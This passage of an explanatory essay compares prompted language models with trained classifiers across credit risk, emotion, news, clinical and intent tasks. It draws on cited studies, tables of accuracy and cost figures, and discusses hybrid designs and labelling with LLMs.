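Prompting won easily on news, where category names like "Sports" and "Business" have clear meanings. On credit risk it did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50.7%. The other methods did better than chance, so the task was feasible. Haiku labelled 77% to 85% of applicants as at risk, although only half of them were. It therefore caught at least 80% of the risky applicants but recognised no more than 26% of the safe ones.

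Haiku both writes and answers the ten yes-or-no questions. After each round of training, the software reports which categories the logistic regression confuses, how often each feature gets a "yes" in each category, and how much accuracy drops when that feature is removed. Haiku keeps the useful questions and replaces the others. After up to 15 rounds, the credit features included "is revolving debt above 40% of the limit?" and "are there fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts?"

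Haiku can easily check whether 45 is more than 40, but it lacked the information the labels supplied about where to set the threshold and how much weight to give that answer relative to the other nine.

On the emotion task, the revision replaced generic questions, such as whether a comment has exclamation marks, with questions aimed at a particular confusion, such as whether the comment describes a concrete threat. On the news task, ten yes-or-no answers captured too little of the text, and revising the questions didn't help.

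Each dataset had only 500 items, split 80/20, so each of the three test splits had about 100. The 18-point gap between prompting and the revised features on credit risk is too big to blame on sample size, but the 2.3-point lead on emotions is within the variation between splits. Butler and colleagues also didn't train boosted trees on the credit figures themselves, which would be the obvious choice for a lender. TF-IDF is a weak substitute because it treats "41" and "42" as unrelated words.

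A stronger model might do better on credit risk, but larger models can also struggle to classify emotions. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna fell far behind a fine-tuned encoder on comments from the same collection.

### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on arbitrary boundaries. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifier in each of 24 published papers with Jev, keeping the paper's test data, label definitions and scoring. Jev is a commercial model that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. It needs no training, so it counts as a prompted model here.

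Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the published method hadn't learned from the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had.

Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions that the labels' names don't reveal. In one dataset of implicit hate speech, for example, annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

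Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points from a full search for better questions using labelled data. So either most of what the labels contribute is hard to put into a sentence, or conventions explain less of the shortfall than the count of 18 suggests. A language model drafted the list of causes and one of the researchers checked it, so I wouldn't rely heavily on that count.

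It is also unclear what a trained classifier gains by reproducing such labels more accurately. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models label texts from 14 political-science studies, and labelled the same texts themselves using the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed about. On such texts, a higher score may only mean that the classifier has learned one group of annotators' habits.

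Our moderators may want a classifier to copy those habits, since users expect similar messages to get similar treatment. There is less reason to copy them if the labels came from crowd workers who saw each message for ten seconds.

### Numbers and tables

Medical prediction is the best-studied case of classification from numbers. In 2025, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* compared boosted trees with GPT-4 on health records from two sources. The trees had AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.894, and GPT-4 had 0.629 and 0.602. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical tasks. None beat the conventional models except Gemini 2 Flash, which was slightly ahead on one measure of one task.

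Those models are old, but the gap on tabular data remained in 2026. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both tables of measurements and doctors' notes, so we can separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. The table gives AUROCs for predicting patient readmission within 30 days.

| Input | GPT-5, prompted | Best trained model on the table |
|---|---|---|
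| Table of measurements | 0.657 | 0.825 |
| Discharge notes | 0.863 | – |
| Both together | 0.738 | – |

GPT-5 scored higher using the notes than the trained model did using the table. But GPT-5 scored much lower when given both than with the notes alone. The numbers apparently interfered with its use of the notes, much as irrelevant details interfered in the tests of reasoning.

Prompting also beat fine-tuning on clinical notes. DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths in hospital from the first day's notes with an AUROC of 0.908. GatorTron, a medical encoder fine-tuned on the task, reached 0.880, even though its pretraining had included notes from the same source. A doctor writing a note has already picked out what matters and described it in words, so a language model can apply its medical knowledge. With a table, somebody still has to work out what a particular combination of values means for these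 patients.

Other studies agree that prompted models struggle with risk estimates, though not always on ranking:

- GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.589 when asked to predict epilepsy after a head injury, according to *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026).
- *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* found that GPT models ranked patients about as well as a conventional model did, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.
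- In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, predictions of death in intensive care changed substantially with the prompt.

Trained classifiers lose their advantage when there is very little training data. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, used data on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia, all published after the models' training cutoffs. They put every training patient in the prompt as a list of measurements followed by the outcome. With fewer than about 50 patients, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did better on average than conventional methods. The models needed contextual information to do this, which fits the idea that they were using medical knowledge to make up for the lack of data.

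Zhu and colleagues found the same on one dataset, where GPT-4o predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.860 and the best model trained on ten patients reached 0.800. On an easier dataset, a conventional model trained on ten patients reached 0.994, which left almost no room for medical knowledge to improve the predictions.

*MedJev* (2026) points out that models trained on local records can learn relationships specific to one population and outcome. The trained models do better in these tests because of those relationships, some of which will probably fail at another hospital, as "tonight" did in the restaurant's inbox.

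### Stable tasks with plenty of labels

The best-known case for training text classifiers is *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024), which compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on four tasks: the tone of economic news, support for a Supreme Court nominee in tweets, emotions in German political texts, and nationalist parties' positions on European integration. With a moderate number of labels, the encoders did better on all four, and by more on the specialised tasks. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) reached a similar conclusion on 16 datasets, mostly with models that are very weak by current standards.

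Two years later, the finding still partly holds. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on texts about political conflict beat prompted models 100 to 6,000 times larger. Jev's 4 wins out of 38 also support it, although Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of their 24 papers as likely hard cases. However, the results on clinical notes show that fine-tuned encoders don't always win. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

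In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained classifiers on increasing numbers of labelled examples and recorded how many each one needed to clearly overtake Jev. DeBERTa is a fine-tuned encoder, and the scores are macro-F1 with the full training set.

| Task | Labels in dataset | Jev, no training | TF-IDF | DeBERTa | Examples DeBERTa needs to overtake Jev |
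|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 0.645 | 0.703 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.870 | 250–500 |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.980 | More than 14,939 |

TF-IDF with logistic regression, the plain feature-based classifier, beat Jev only on hate speech. On the other four tasks, it did not beat Jev with any amount of the available training data. The claim that "trained classifiers still win" is therefore mostly about pretrained networks that were also trained on labelled data.

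The required number of examples rises with the number of categories, but Jev is also weakest on the tasks with few categories, so we can't tell whether the number of categories or Jev's weakness matters more. On the last two tasks, each system chose from a short list of about 20 labels that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing among all 150.

A small language model can also learn from fewer examples than DeBERTa needs. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a version of LoRA, and it overtook Jev with at most 100 examples on hate speech and financial sentiment, and at most 2,500 on the other tasks. On the 150-label task, however, its lead was tiny and disappeared under a stricter method of choosing the final model.

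Nearly all these tests use new texts from the same source as the training data, so they don't measure how well trained classifiers handle a change of source. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, one of the encoders scored about 16 points lower when moved to a different emotion dataset, a drop larger than most of the leads in the table. Changing only how common each category is does much less harm. When Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 such changes, DeBERTa's calibration held up about as well as Jev's or slightly better.

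### Does it take a generative model?

Some other ways to classify a text without labelled examples cost much less than prompting a large model. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models from four families on 22 English datasets. All of them match a text against a description of each label, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", but they do so in different ways.

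An inference model treats the description as a claim and scores whether it follows from the text, as in the SNLI task. An embedding model turns the text and each description into vectors u and v and picks the description with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A reranker, built for search engines, scores how relevant each description is to the text. A generative model gets all the descriptions as a multiple-choice question, and the label is the option whose token is most probable.

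| Family | Best model overall | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Generative model | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Inference model | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

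So a generative model isn't necessary, at least when the comparison stops at 12 billion parameters. Aarab set that limit to include only models that are cheap to run. Generative models improved faster with size than any other family, so a frontier model would probably outperform this reranker, but these results can't confirm that.

The winning model, Qwen3-Reranker, is also closer to a prompted model than its name suggests, because it works by prompting a language model to judge whether a description is relevant. It is a large pretrained network further trained to match texts with descriptions. OpenAI did something similar for policies with gpt-oss-safeguard.

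For sentiment, the inference model, with about 300 million parameters, nearly matched the reranker, which has 8 billion. Embedding models offered the best balance of accuracy and speed, and their speed advantage over rerankers grows with the number of labels. With 77 kinds of banking request, an embedding model computes the 77 label vectors once and then needs one pass per message, while a reranker needs 77 passes per message.

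### What each approach costs

Running a classifier has become cheap enough that computation often isn't what decides the matter. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of $0.05 per 1,000 texts for Jev, so a million messages would cost about $50. They also measured what it cost to improve on a plain prompt with 500 training labels and a separate validation set. For each method, they worked out how much of the gap to the published classifier it closed:

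share closed = (new score − prompt's score) / (published score − prompt's score)

On one dataset of opinions in social-media posts, the prompt scored 60.7, better questions raised that to 77.0, and the published classifier had 81.2. The share closed is 16.3 / 20.5, or 80%. These are the medians over 13 tasks:

| Method | Share of gap closed | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
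| Searching for better questions, then logistic regression on Jev's answers | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

Šuppa and Kopčan developed the question search on eight of these tasks, including their test data, which would normally make me distrust the 72%. But the search closed the same share of the gap on five more tasks chosen afterwards by a fixed rule.

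The search took 11 minutes, and an hour on a rented GPU costs only a few dollars, but labelling the data takes much longer. The search used between 876 and 1,500 labels, including those in the validation set. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per message, labelling takes 7 to 12 hours, and some of it has to be redone whenever the rule changes. A prompt also needs a labelled check set, but a smaller one.

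Trained classifiers have the advantage when volume is very high or speed is critical. TF-IDF runs on an ordinary processor, and Iqbal and colleagues trained and ran DeBERTa on a single 12 GB graphics card. Their main runs with Jev, about 16,000 requests, took around two hours. A prompted model would cost more to run if it also wrote out its reasoning.

### Combining the two

The cheapest combination works like Kramár and colleagues' probe, which passed a case to a prompted model only when its own prediction was uncertain. If the small classifier costs c per text, the large model costs C, and a share q of texts is passed on, the average cost per text is c + qC. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa sorted survey responses by topic, and GPT-3.5 took over when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. The pair reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything.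 This is one survey and an old model, so the percentages won't carry over. The cut-off won't carry over to tasks with only two labels, because the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5 and no text would be passed on.

This design relies on the small classifier reporting low confidence when it is wrong, which it may not do after a distribution shift. A test on familiar data won't reveal this weakness. Shen and colleagues' detector was nearly always confident on unfamiliar domains, so it would have passed almost nothing to the second model. Moderators can guard against this by also sending a random sample of confident cases for review.

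Trained classifiers can do better than prompted models. Jev fell short of the published accuracy on 6 of 13 test sets when it answered everything. On three of those six, it usually reached the published accuracy when it answered only the texts it was confident about, which made up 41% to 87% of the total. This comparison favours Jev, because the published methods had to label the difficult texts too. Still, the result suggests using a prompt for the clear cases and a trained classifier or a person for the rest.

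Language models can also supply the inputs to a trained classifier, as with Butler and colleagues' features. Finding those features took about 5,000 calls to Haiku, but labelling a new text takes one call, the same as ordinary prompting. A person can read the ten questions and dispute any of them, which matters for a lender who has to explain a refusal. However, Haiku also answers the questions, and any wrong answer feeds directly into the calculation. In the epilepsy study, the researchers instead gave trained classifiers embeddings from language models, which worked much better than asking GPT-5.2 for a prediction. In the brain haemorrhage study, conversely, putting a small trained model's output in GPT's prompt brought only modest improvements.

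Finally, a prompted model can label the training data for a small classifier. McKenzie and colleagues' probes learned from conversations that GPT-4o had written and labelled. At Jev's price, labels for 10,000 messages would cost 50 cents. Random mistakes in those labels do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the true probability of a threat is p and the model flips each label at random with probability e. A classifier that fits these labels well learns the probability

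p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is below 0.5, p′ is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so with enough data the classifier still learns to assign the right labels.

Systematic mistakes don't cancel out like this. If the prompted model never treats a home address as a threat, it mislabels every such message, and the small classifier learns to make the same mistake. Training on a model's labels therefore saves money on tasks the model can already do. On the tasks in this section, the moderators would still have to label at least some of the messages themselves.
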